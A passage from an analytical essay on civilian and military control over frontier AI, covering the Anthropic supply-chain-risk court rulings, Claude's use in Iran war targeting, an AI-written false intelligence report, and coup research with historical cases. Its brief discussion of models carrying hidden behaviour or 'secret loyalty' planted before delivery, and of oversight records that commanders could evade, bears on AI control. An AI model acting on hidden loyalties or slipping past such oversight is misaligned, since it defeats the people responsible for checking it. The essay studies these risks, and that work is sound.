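|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on August 27, 2026 | A panel upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |
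| Court's view of the government's motive | It wanted to punish public criticism | It acted on a refused contract term |

In the California case, the government failed to support the claim in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once it is running on defence systems. The government then conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become so hostile in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that it should have given the company a chance to respond before acting. She also pointed out that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic was essential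 to national security rather than a threat to it.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no constitutional authority for his order, and said the department may choose any supplier it likes.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Anthropic may well have noble intentions. But the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas found no retaliation, because the department kept seeking a deal even after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI. Lin had concluded from the same talks that officials would quietly have made a deal once they had punished the company in public. Her reading seems to fit the March 4 email better, but Michael may simply have been keen to get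 a contract signed while his superiors were angry.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor acts in good faith. National Law Review suggests that a software supplier could qualify for designation just because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. In support of the department, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

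Without the backdoor theory, the department still has one argument, which is that Anthropic could build hidden behaviour into a model before delivering it. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are enormous and opaque, so tests before deployment might well miss such a change. This is the secret-loyalty problem that worries Forethought, here raised by a buyer about its supplier. But it applies to every company that sells the Pentagon a model, and is a better argument for more testing than for banning one supplier.

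On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it on defence work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted that the designation would not survive in court, and they have so far been half right.

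### Claude in the Iran war

The US armed forces were using Anthropic's model, Claude, to fight Iran while officials were calling the company a danger to national security. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that helps staff find and choose targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools also helped synthesise intelligence and assemble strike packages.

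A single officer checking a thousand targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, which leaves little time to think, but 50 officers sharing the work would have had more than an hour for each. We therefore can't judge whether human approval meant much without knowing how many people reviewed the list. Kane and Chaudhry still worry that it may not have, because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates encourages people to defer to it.

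The military was still using Claude in late March, mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The six-month phase-out allowed this, but the continued use is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was an intolerable risk. It does support the department's worry about depending on one company. Michael also complained in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology during active operations, referring to a remark an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

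Officers had far more influence over how the models were used than over which ones the department bought, which civilians decided. Central Command used Claude for targeting, and the public accounts don't show how closely any civilian supervised that work.

### The Chinese ship

During the same war, US forces almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report, written with AI, that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the military in the spring. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

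Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at where the report had come from. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

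The story relies on anonymous sources, though four of them described the preparations. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Nobody has said publicly who would have given the final order to board. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model was under direct human supervision throughout.

This case is awkward for theories of civilian control because nobody disobeyed anyone. One of Cohn's conditions is that the military must not unduly influence the content of civilians' orders. An officer who exaggerates a threat breaks that condition on purpose, but this analyst could have led superiors to the same bad decision by accident. The second use of AI may have done the most harm, because it made an unchecked guess look like a finished intelligence product. According to intelligence experts cited in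 Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. Hegseth's memorandum pushed AI out to personnel at every level of classification, which makes such mistakes more likely, but there is no evidence that it led to this one.

### The June orders and the release controls

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on early access to AI models that companies had not yet released. The order set up a voluntary framework for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave other companies reason to doubt that they could safely decline a voluntary test.

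If The Cairo Review is right, Amazon's warning helped prompt the government's strongest action yet against a frontier model. The Review's account mentions no military commander.

On June 5 Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden memorandum from October 2024. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, all in civilian posts, including the secretaries of state and war, the intelligence chiefs and several White House advisers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is not on the list.

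Much of the memorandum turns the government's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by the government IT supplier Carahsoft. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with administration policy. The law firm also expects the Pentagon to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, perhaps radically.

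The memorandum bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders responsible at every level. The ban does not address Amodei's worry about surveillance that the law permits. Kane and Chaudhry find a more basic gap in that the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI without assigning any particular office to ensure it or directing money to the work. It still requires new models to reach users within a month.

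### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A few days earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

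Despite its name, the Force is a committee. Clayton's job brings AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Clayton will also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. An intelligence chief would not normally do that. He is still a civilian, and none of the named members is a serving officer.

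"Super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's AI office has also been renamed, but the change gives it no new powers, and under the January memorandum it answers to the same civilians as before.

### Civilian direction of military adoption

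The public record does not show military control of AI development. Officers do not run the sites where companies train frontier models, and nothing suggests that the defence budget pays for much of the training. One partial sign of control is that the department and its contractors already have custody of working copies, since Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. But those copies do not improve, and the department still depends on companies for new models. Hegseth wants each new model within 30 days because old ones quickly fall behind.

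Civilians have largely directed the military's adoption of frontier AI, and a few of them have made most of the decisions. One of them, Michael, negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the case for banning it, received the monthly progress reports, was responsible for setting up the board that waives rules, and then joined the Super Intelligence Force. Congress funded the work and received notices. The courts have been the main check from outside the executive branch, but they disagree with each other.

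The government's power over AI companies now goes beyond deciding what the armed forces buy. It can delay a release, and it can cut a company off from defence work for refusing a contract term. This looks like the start of the soft nationalisation that The Cairo Review expects. The companies keep their staff, chips and other customers. Anthropic has done well despite the ban, and the Washington court noted that its reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

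Serving officers may have had more influence than the public record shows. Parts of Hegseth's strategy are in classified annexes, and officers can press for a technology in private meetings. Their public silence about the Anthropic ban is hard to interpret because Hegseth has removed a number of senior officers. A group of retired officers did take a public position, joining former civilian heads of the services in a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

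The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change the balance by giving officers their own permanent organisation for autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon drew up the plan itself, under a civilian secretary.

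## The case that armed forces would obey

American officers gave no public sign in 2025 or 2026 of resisting civilian decisions about AI. One reason to expect them to keep obeying, even if AI came to determine who holds power, is that soldiers in rich democracies have always had the weapons to seize power and have almost never tried.

### How often soldiers seize power

The political scientists Powell and Thyne compiled the most widely used count of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They include failed attempts, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. According to VOA's *Coups in Africa*, they counted 492 attempts from 1950 to early October 2023, of which 245 succeeded. Africa had 220 attempts, Latin America 146 and Europe 17.

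The total number of coup attempts is probably now close to 500. ADF, a magazine about African security, reports a failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024, then takeovers in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar and a failed attempt in Benin in late 2025. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and have announced substantial revisions, so the number will change. The University of Illinois Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses wider categories and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies.

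A draft study, *Coups and regimes*, counts 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country in one year). On average, a country had about a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, and about a 2 per cent chance of a successful one. But these averages are a poor guide to the risk in the United States, because the risk differs so much from country to country.

### Wealth, democracy and past coups

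Recent coup attempts have mostly happened in very poor countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, an essay from about 2016, found that 22 of the 29 attempts since 2010 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development index. Attempts worldwide fell from about a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year by the 2010s.

In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, finds that the risk of a coup is higher in countries that are poor, have a history of coups, or have a government somewhere between established democracy and entrenched dictatorship. These conditions tend to occur together, but each seems to have its own statistical effect. Economic growth is not enough to prevent coups. Thailand has had about 20 since 1932, despite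 having one of the world's fastest-growing economies since 1960.

Singh admits that nobody knows why wealth and settled government protect a country from coups. Citizens and soldiers may regard the government as legitimate, or its institutions may be good at catching plots early. The answer matters for AI because better surveillance should make rich democracies safer if their safety depends on catching plotters. But if it depends on legitimacy, a disputed election could remove much of that protection, however good the surveillance.

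### Why officers wait for each other

Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why some coups succeed, using a dataset of attempts from 1950 to 2000 and long interviews with participants in Ghana. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of the book, Orbach says that earlier writers treated a coup either as a battle, won by the stronger side, or as a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side. Singh treats it as a coordination problem, in which each officer tries to guess which side the others will join and then joins that side.

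Officers do this partly to protect themselves, since the losers may go to prison or die. They also dread a civil war between parts of the same army. Some told Singh they had backed the side that was starting to win, although they would have preferred the other.

This is why plotters hurry to the radio station and announce that they have already won. In Moscow in 1991, the generals who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's camp spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

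A simple calculation shows how much confidence an officer might need. It is an illustration and not Singh's own model. Suppose that joining a successful coup gains an officer G, joining a failed one costs L, and staying out costs nothing. If p is the chance of success, joining pays on average only when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L)

A colonel in a rich democracy might gain 10 units from promotion under the new rulers if the coup succeeded, and lose 40 units (career, pension and liberty) if it failed. The threshold is 40 / (10 + 40) = 0.8, so the colonel would join only if more than 80 per cent sure that the coup would work. A badly paid officer in a poor country might gain 30 and lose only 20, and would join if more than 40 per cent sure.

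The colonel's estimate of p depends mainly on what other officers will do. In a country that has never had a coup, each officer expects the rest to stay in barracks, so each stays too. Past coups make the next one easier because officers have learned from them that their colleagues might join.

The same mechanism can break down quickly if the new rulers would punish officers who held back. With a penalty of K for holding back, the threshold falls to L / (G + L + K). If K is 30, the colonel in the example will join when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. A convincing announcement of victory therefore raises the apparent chance of success and makes caution look more dangerous.

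The calculation also helps explain why about half of all coup attempts succeed. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. If so, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and is weak evidence of how easy governments are to overthrow. In a country where nobody attempts a coup, the odds have probably never looked good enough to potential plotters.

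### Rank and the chance of success

Singh divides coup plotters into generals, middle-ranking officers from major to colonel, and everyone from captain down. He finds that coups are more likely to succeed the higher the leader's rank. Generals have the connections and standing to persuade others that the outcome is settled.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. "Elite officers" belong to the political leadership, for example as defence ministers, service chiefs or members of a ruling junta, and "combat officers" are everyone else. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent. Gamal Abdel Nasser counts as a combat officer in Egypt's 1952 coup and an elite officer in the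 1954 one, when he was still a colonel but sat on the junta.

Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, another review of Singh's book, objects that senior officers may simply command more force. That is possible, but majors and colonels directly lead the fighting units, so one would expect them to do better if force alone decided the outcome.

These findings are mostly reassuring for civilian control in the United States. The officers with the best chance of success are the service chiefs and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whom the president chooses and the Senate confirms. They are few and conspicuous, and they have little left to gain because they have already reached the top of their profession.

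Singh's critics think he underrates loyalty. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach finds that belief mattered more elsewhere. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and senior generals seemed divided until the emperor ordered them to put the revolt down. After that, no important general could support the rebels. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar point in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. A 1967 coup attempt in Ghana collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than a guess about who would win.

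If these critics are right, the case for obedience is stronger in countries where soldiers believe in the constitution and weaker if soldiers disagree about who the lawful leader is.

### The dismissal of Douglas MacArthur

In April 1951, during the Korean War, Harry Truman, an unpopular president, fired Douglas MacArthur, the most celebrated general in the country. MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces there and wanted to extend the war to China, while Truman wanted to keep it limited. In December 1950, Washington had ordered commanders to clear their public statements on policy. MacArthur ignored that order in March when he issued an ultimatum to the Chinese commander. On April 5, the Republican leader in the House read aloud a letter in which MacArthur criticised the policy of limited war.

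The Joint Chiefs agreed that MacArthur should go, and Truman relieved him on April 11. MacArthur gave up his command and flew home. Enormous crowds greeted him, Congress invited him to speak, and polls found most of the public on his side. He used this popularity to argue against Truman in speeches and Senate hearings, while the troops in Korea took their orders from his successor, Matthew Ridgway.

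MacArthur had been shirking, in Feaver's sense, for months, and Truman was slow to punish it. But when Truman finally dismissed him, neither MacArthur nor the army resisted. The episode is good evidence that the norm of civilian control can survive a popular general and a weak president. It doesn't show what would happen if the Joint Chiefs sided with the general. Without their support, MacArthur had almost no chance of resisting successfully, and he could still fight for his policy lawfully.

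### What troops say about unlawful orders

The leaders of a coup need junior soldiers to follow unlawful orders. Troops who would refuse such orders are therefore an obstacle to a rebellious general as well as to a lawless president.

In 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, who analysed the answers, described the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Air Force Times, 2025). According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80 per cent understood that they have a duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them. Respondents also described in their own words when they would disobey a superior.

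If the sample were random, a result of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. A larger doubt, as with the paratroopers of the 1970s, is whether soldiers would do what they tell a survey. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter herself calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question". Even if the result is accurate, one soldier in five did not show a clear understanding of the duty, and a plotter or a president could look for units where that share is higher.

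### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration has tested obedience more directly by dismissing many of the country's most senior officers. According to Brooks, those Trump fired in his first two months included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the Navy and the Coast Guard, the Air Force's vice chief and the services' top lawyers. He later removed the heads of the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Naval Academy, the Naval Special Warfare Command and the Navy Reserve, as well as the US military representative to NATO.

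The removals continued in 2026. In *The State of Civil-Military Relations Is Concerning*, Drezner cites a Reuters report that Vice Admiral Fred Kacher had lost his post as director of the Joint Staff, which he had held only since December. American forces were then gathering in the Middle East for possible strikes on Iran.

None of these officers is known to have refused to leave. This is strong evidence against fears of a coup, because losing a command gives an officer both a grievance and a last chance to act on it. Brooks concludes that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military", and that when senior officers have pushed back since 2001, they have stayed within constitutional norms. Singh's account suggests why removing the officers was fairly safe for the government. Officers who lose their posts on different days have no single moment when they could all resist together.

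But the removals also made it harder to interpret the obedience of those who remain. Brooks says that Trump chose replacements he considered more loyal to his agenda. Drezner expects them to give civilian leaders only sycophantic advice. He quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who warns that the administration has filled senior legal posts with loyalists and fired or sidelined government lawyers who disagreed. Officers rely on those lawyers to tell them whether an order is lawful.

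### Who should check a president

If officers obey a president they distrust, someone else has to restrain that president. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, say that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people should check contentious policies. The reasoning is that voters cannot remove a general who blocks a good policy, as they can a senator. An officer corps that stopped one bad policy would also have shown that it could stop any other policy. The Constitution already gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and write their rules.

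Research on coups supports this view, because soldiers who claim to be rescuing a constitution often give unreliable accounts of their motives. Some plotters told Singh in interviews, convincingly, that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He then learned that they had begun considering a coup years earlier, in very different circumstances.

The results of coups are also discouraging. Albrecht and colleagues found that in dictatorships, coup attempts by elite officers had no significant effect on the chance of democracy but made a change to another dictatorship more than ten times as likely. Attempts by combat officers roughly doubled the chance of democracy but made a new dictatorship about seven times as likely.

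If the job is left to civilians, they may not do it. Goldsmith says that courts cannot review some of the Defense Department's legal violations and that Congress has been "sadly passive". Other checks have worked better. At a panel that Drezner moderated, scholars of civil–military relations pointed to the backlash against National Guard deployments and to governors' authority over their own Guard units. One of them, Kori Schake, worried less about whether soldiers would obey an unlawful order than about the decisions that lead to one. On that view, Congress should act long before a soldier has to decide whether to obey.

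### Limits of the evidence

Coup statistics measure only the most extreme defiance, and leave out quieter shirking and public pressure from officers. In 2007 the Turkish army posted a statement on its website to put pressure on the government. Even in Britain, which is as safe from coups as almost any country, the head of the armed forces criticised the leader of the opposition on television in 2015 over nuclear weapons. A low coup rate is thus good evidence that officers won't overthrow a government over AI, but weak evidence that they will carry out its AI policy faithfully.

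The United States has gone 237 years under its Constitution without a coup, but that record does not rule out some risk. By a common rule of thumb, n years without an event are consistent with an annual risk of up to about 3/n, which here is 1.3 per cent. The record of other rich democracies supports a lower estimate, if the future resembles the past.

The conditions that keep armed forces obedient may not last. Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, argues that international norms against coups have weakened and will probably keep weakening. A country can also lose the settled democracy that protected it from coups. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, a student project, found that the strongest predictor of a coup was the influence soldiers already had in government. An officer corps that ran a country's most powerful AI systems would have a great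 deal of that influence.

AI could also change the joining threshold. If control of the state came with control of transformative AI, the prize might be far larger. The threshold would fall from 80 per cent to 20 if the colonel's gain rose from 10 to 160 and the loss stayed at 40. But coup leaders would probably keep most of that prize and offer the colonel an ordinary promotion.

A bigger worry is that machines could do the work of officers who refuse to join a coup. In Singh's account, plotters fail when other officers won't join them, so this would weaken a protection against coups. But AI might also help governments detect plots, and the risk of a war between automated forces could deter people who would have risked a skirmish. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, since no past coup offers a close parallel.

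Obedience protects a constitution only while the orders are lawful. Generals sometimes help a leader seize power illegally, and the Journal of Democracy article *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* tries to explain why. The Cline Center classes the assault on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 as an attempted "auto-coup", or self-coup. Six days later, while Trump was still commander in chief, all the members of the Joint Chiefs put the law above him by signing a memorandum that called the events an assault on the constitutional process and affirmed that Joe Biden's coming inauguration accorded with the Constitution.

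That choice was unusually clear because the election had a certified winner. In June 2025, National Guard troops and Marines deployed to Los Angeles in support of Trump's immigration policy, although lawyers disputed whether the deployment was legal. The troops obeyed, as the law expects of soldiers whose orders are not plainly criminal. The same habit of obedience that makes a military coup so unlikely could help a president who moved towards a self-coup in small, arguably legal steps.

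## The case that armed forces would act on their own

Soldiers in rich democracies almost never overthrow their governments, but officers can take a decision away from civilians without a coup. They can offer only one workable plan, start a war that the cabinet then has to accept, or hold a weapon that makes politicians wary of opposing them. New technology can make each of these easier. In the best-known cases, though, politics had usually broken down before the officers acted.

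### Four ways technology can loosen civilian control

Officers often know more than the people who oversee them. When a general says an operation is impossible, a minister may not be able to tell whether that is true or the general just dislikes it. Fewer outsiders can check such claims when the system is more technical.

Military operations can also move faster than political decisions. If an enemy could destroy a capital within minutes, commanders may have no time to consult anyone, so governments have sometimes used predelegation, or advance permission to use a weapon without a fresh order. The United States and Britain both did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) argues that AI will go much further than predelegation by running the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any country that insists on human approval, or even on a human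 supervisor who can step in, will lose. He cites reports that Israeli commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each target that an AI system called Lavender gave them. That is evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but not that a slower side would lose. If Lacey is right, civilians would have to exercise control before a war, by setting the system's goals and limits, and the officers who configured it would have a great deal of influence.

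Possessing weapons gives armed forces leverage, which is one reason American civilian leaders at first refused them custody of atomic bombs. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013), a collection of case studies, describes the resulting dilemma in Feaver's terms. A government wants its weapons "always" to work when it orders their use and "never" to work otherwise. Dispersing weapons and authorising commanders in advance to use them serve the first goal, while locking weapons up in a few places serves the second. In practice, procedures tend to favour the first goal.

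Finally, some armies see themselves as the nation's guardians and the government as temporary. An officer who believes this expects to be honoured for disobeying. Technology can provoke officers who already hold this belief, though it doesn't create the belief. The provocation is stronger if they think politicians are about to bargain away a weapon the country needs.

### How AI changes the odds of getting caught

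In the worked example of Feaver's formula, a general with 10 units to gain by stalling and 40 to lose obeys only when p, the chance of punishment, is above 0.25. AI can affect both parts of that chance:

p = d × q

where d is the chance that civilians discover the disobedience and q is the chance that they punish it once they know.

Suppose q is 0.5. If officers rely on paper and conversation, d might be 0.4, so p is 0.2 and the general disobeys. An AI system that automatically records every instruction and action might raise d to 0.9, so p is 0.45 and the general obeys. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, discusses a proposal for databases to keep an unalterable, explainable record of why an AI agent acted. The institute accepts that armed forces need such explanations, but warns that rushing to deploy agents could push aside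 the testing and ethical review that military operations require.

Records help only if somebody reads them. If inspectors examine a quarter of the records, d falls to 0.225 and p to about 0.11, which is worse than before. They would have to examine about 56 per cent to keep this general obedient, which at the pace of the Iran campaign would have meant reviewing about 190 strikes a day. Someone other than the officers must also hold the records, since an officer who can delete or classify them has little to fear from them.

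Secrecy lowers d further. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, the leaders of the House's defence committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. Civilian overseers made those cuts, which made their own work harder.

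Opaque AI systems mainly lower q. In ordinary planning, specialists catch each other's mistakes, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reaches a decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An officer could therefore blame the machine, and the excuse would often be believable. Just Security reports that in early tests, the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. If such excuses cut q to 0.2, the general would disobey even if civilians discovered every act of disobedience, because p would still be only 0.2.

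Requiring a human to approve each action would not necessarily solve this. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that militaries can formally meet the requirement while opacity, career incentives and people's tendency to trust machines make the approval meaningless.

### Germany, August 1914

On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans". The order, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, does not mention where the army would go. The General Staff had already decided to send most of it west against France, although the immediate crisis was with Russia.

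Later that day, Wilhelm wrongly believed that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. According to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, as reproduced on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), Moltke answered that "it cannot be done". The existing plan used 11,000 trains at ten-minute intervals and had taken a year to prepare. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, who had led the General Staff in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, would have given him a different answer.

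Moltke may have been wrong. General von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway division, learned of the conversation only after the war. According to the military historian Tsouras, Staab took it as an insult and published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men in four armies to the east in ten days. Staab had professional pride at stake and never had to prove his claim. An opinion article in The Globalist even says that the General Staff had planned for exactly this case, but the General Staff had scrapped its separate plan for an eastern deployment in April 1913. The railways could perhaps have carried the army east, but nobody had an up-to-date plan for supplying it there.

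Moltke also had a military objection, that the French could attack from behind. By "cannot" he may therefore have partly meant "should not", and Wilhelm had no independent expert in the room to tell him which. This is good evidence that relying on officers' superior knowledge is dangerous.

Moltke's dispute with Wilhelm over turning the army east is much weaker evidence of defiance. Wilhelm forbade the army to enter Luxembourg until a telegram from George V cleared up the misunderstanding about a British offer, and only then told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want", according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*. Because there was no British offer, nobody knows whether Moltke would have obeyed a firm order to turn east.

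Railways made Germany's war plan rigid, but the decision to keep only one plan mattered more, and the political system made that decision hard to challenge. *Military decision-making in Wilhelmine Germany*, by the historian Annika Mombauer, describes a Kaiser with almost unchecked power and an army divided among competing authorities. The chancellor's name appears on the mobilisation order, but he did not control the war plan. A minister who relied on an AI planning system that only officers could run would be in a similar position, and would need a separate staff able to use it to produce other options.

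### Japan, 1930 to 1936

Japan had an unusually strong tradition of officers who thought they served the nation better than its politicians did. Its 1889 constitution made the emperor commander of the army and navy, and their chiefs of staff could advise him without going through the cabinet.

In 1930, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet signed the London Naval Treaty, which limited Japan to about 60 per cent of America's tonnage in heavy cruisers. The navy's general staff had insisted on 70 per cent. Its chief, Kato Kanji, and his political allies accused the cabinet of infringing the emperor's right of supreme command. The cabinet won and the emperor ratified the treaty, but that November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the next year.

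Army officers went much further in Manchuria. On September 18, 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison there, blew up a short stretch of railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked them. The cabinet tried to contain the fighting, but Hayashi Senjuro, the commander of Japan's army in Korea, sent troops across the border without the emperor's permission. The cabinet then agreed to pay for the operation. By early 1932 the army had occupied most of Manchuria and set up a puppet state.

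Participants later admitted that they had staged the explosion. Historians still argue about how much senior officers in Tokyo knew beforehand. The army staff had sent a general to Mukden to restrain the garrison, but he did not deliver the warning before the fighting began, which looks more like consent than negligence. Nobody seriously punished the plotters, and Hayashi became prime minister in 1937. In terms of the formula, everyone found out about the disobedience, but q was close to zero.

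In February 1936, junior officers in Japan led a revolt that failed once the emperor turned against it. The rebels, about 1,400 soldiers, killed several leading figures, including Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to hold down military spending. The authorities executed 19 people, but the army's leaders then used fear of further violence to gain influence. From May 1936, only serving officers could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister.

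An economic depression, a constitution that let the services bypass the cabinet and repeated leniency towards plotters explain much more of this than technology does. The officers in Manchuria needed only some explosives, a distant garrison and confidence that the public would applaud. The naval treaty is the closest parallel with AI, because a government that agreed to limit military AI might face officers who thought it had left the country defenceless. Japan's example suggests that their objection would be most dangerous where the constitution let them bypass the cabinet.

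### Algiers and the French nuclear test, April 1961

On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. About 25,000 of the roughly 480,000 French troops in Algeria supported them. French scientists were then preparing to test a nuclear device at Reggan, in the Sahara about 1,000 miles south of the coast.

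In Sokolski and Tertrais, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais reconstructed what happened. France's atomic energy commission had postponed the test to May 1 because the device was not ready. After the coup began, Paris ordered the test for April 24 or soon after. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test. According to Yves Rocard, a physicist who helped lead the nuclear programme, someone asked Thiry not to detonate the "little bomb" and to keep it for the rebels. Thiry gave a vague answer and seems to have hesitated for about a day. Engineers at the site feared that Algiers would use the device to blackmail Paris, and they urged him to hurry. They sent an empty convoy under guard to the test tower, while one of them drove the device's core there in a small Citroën.

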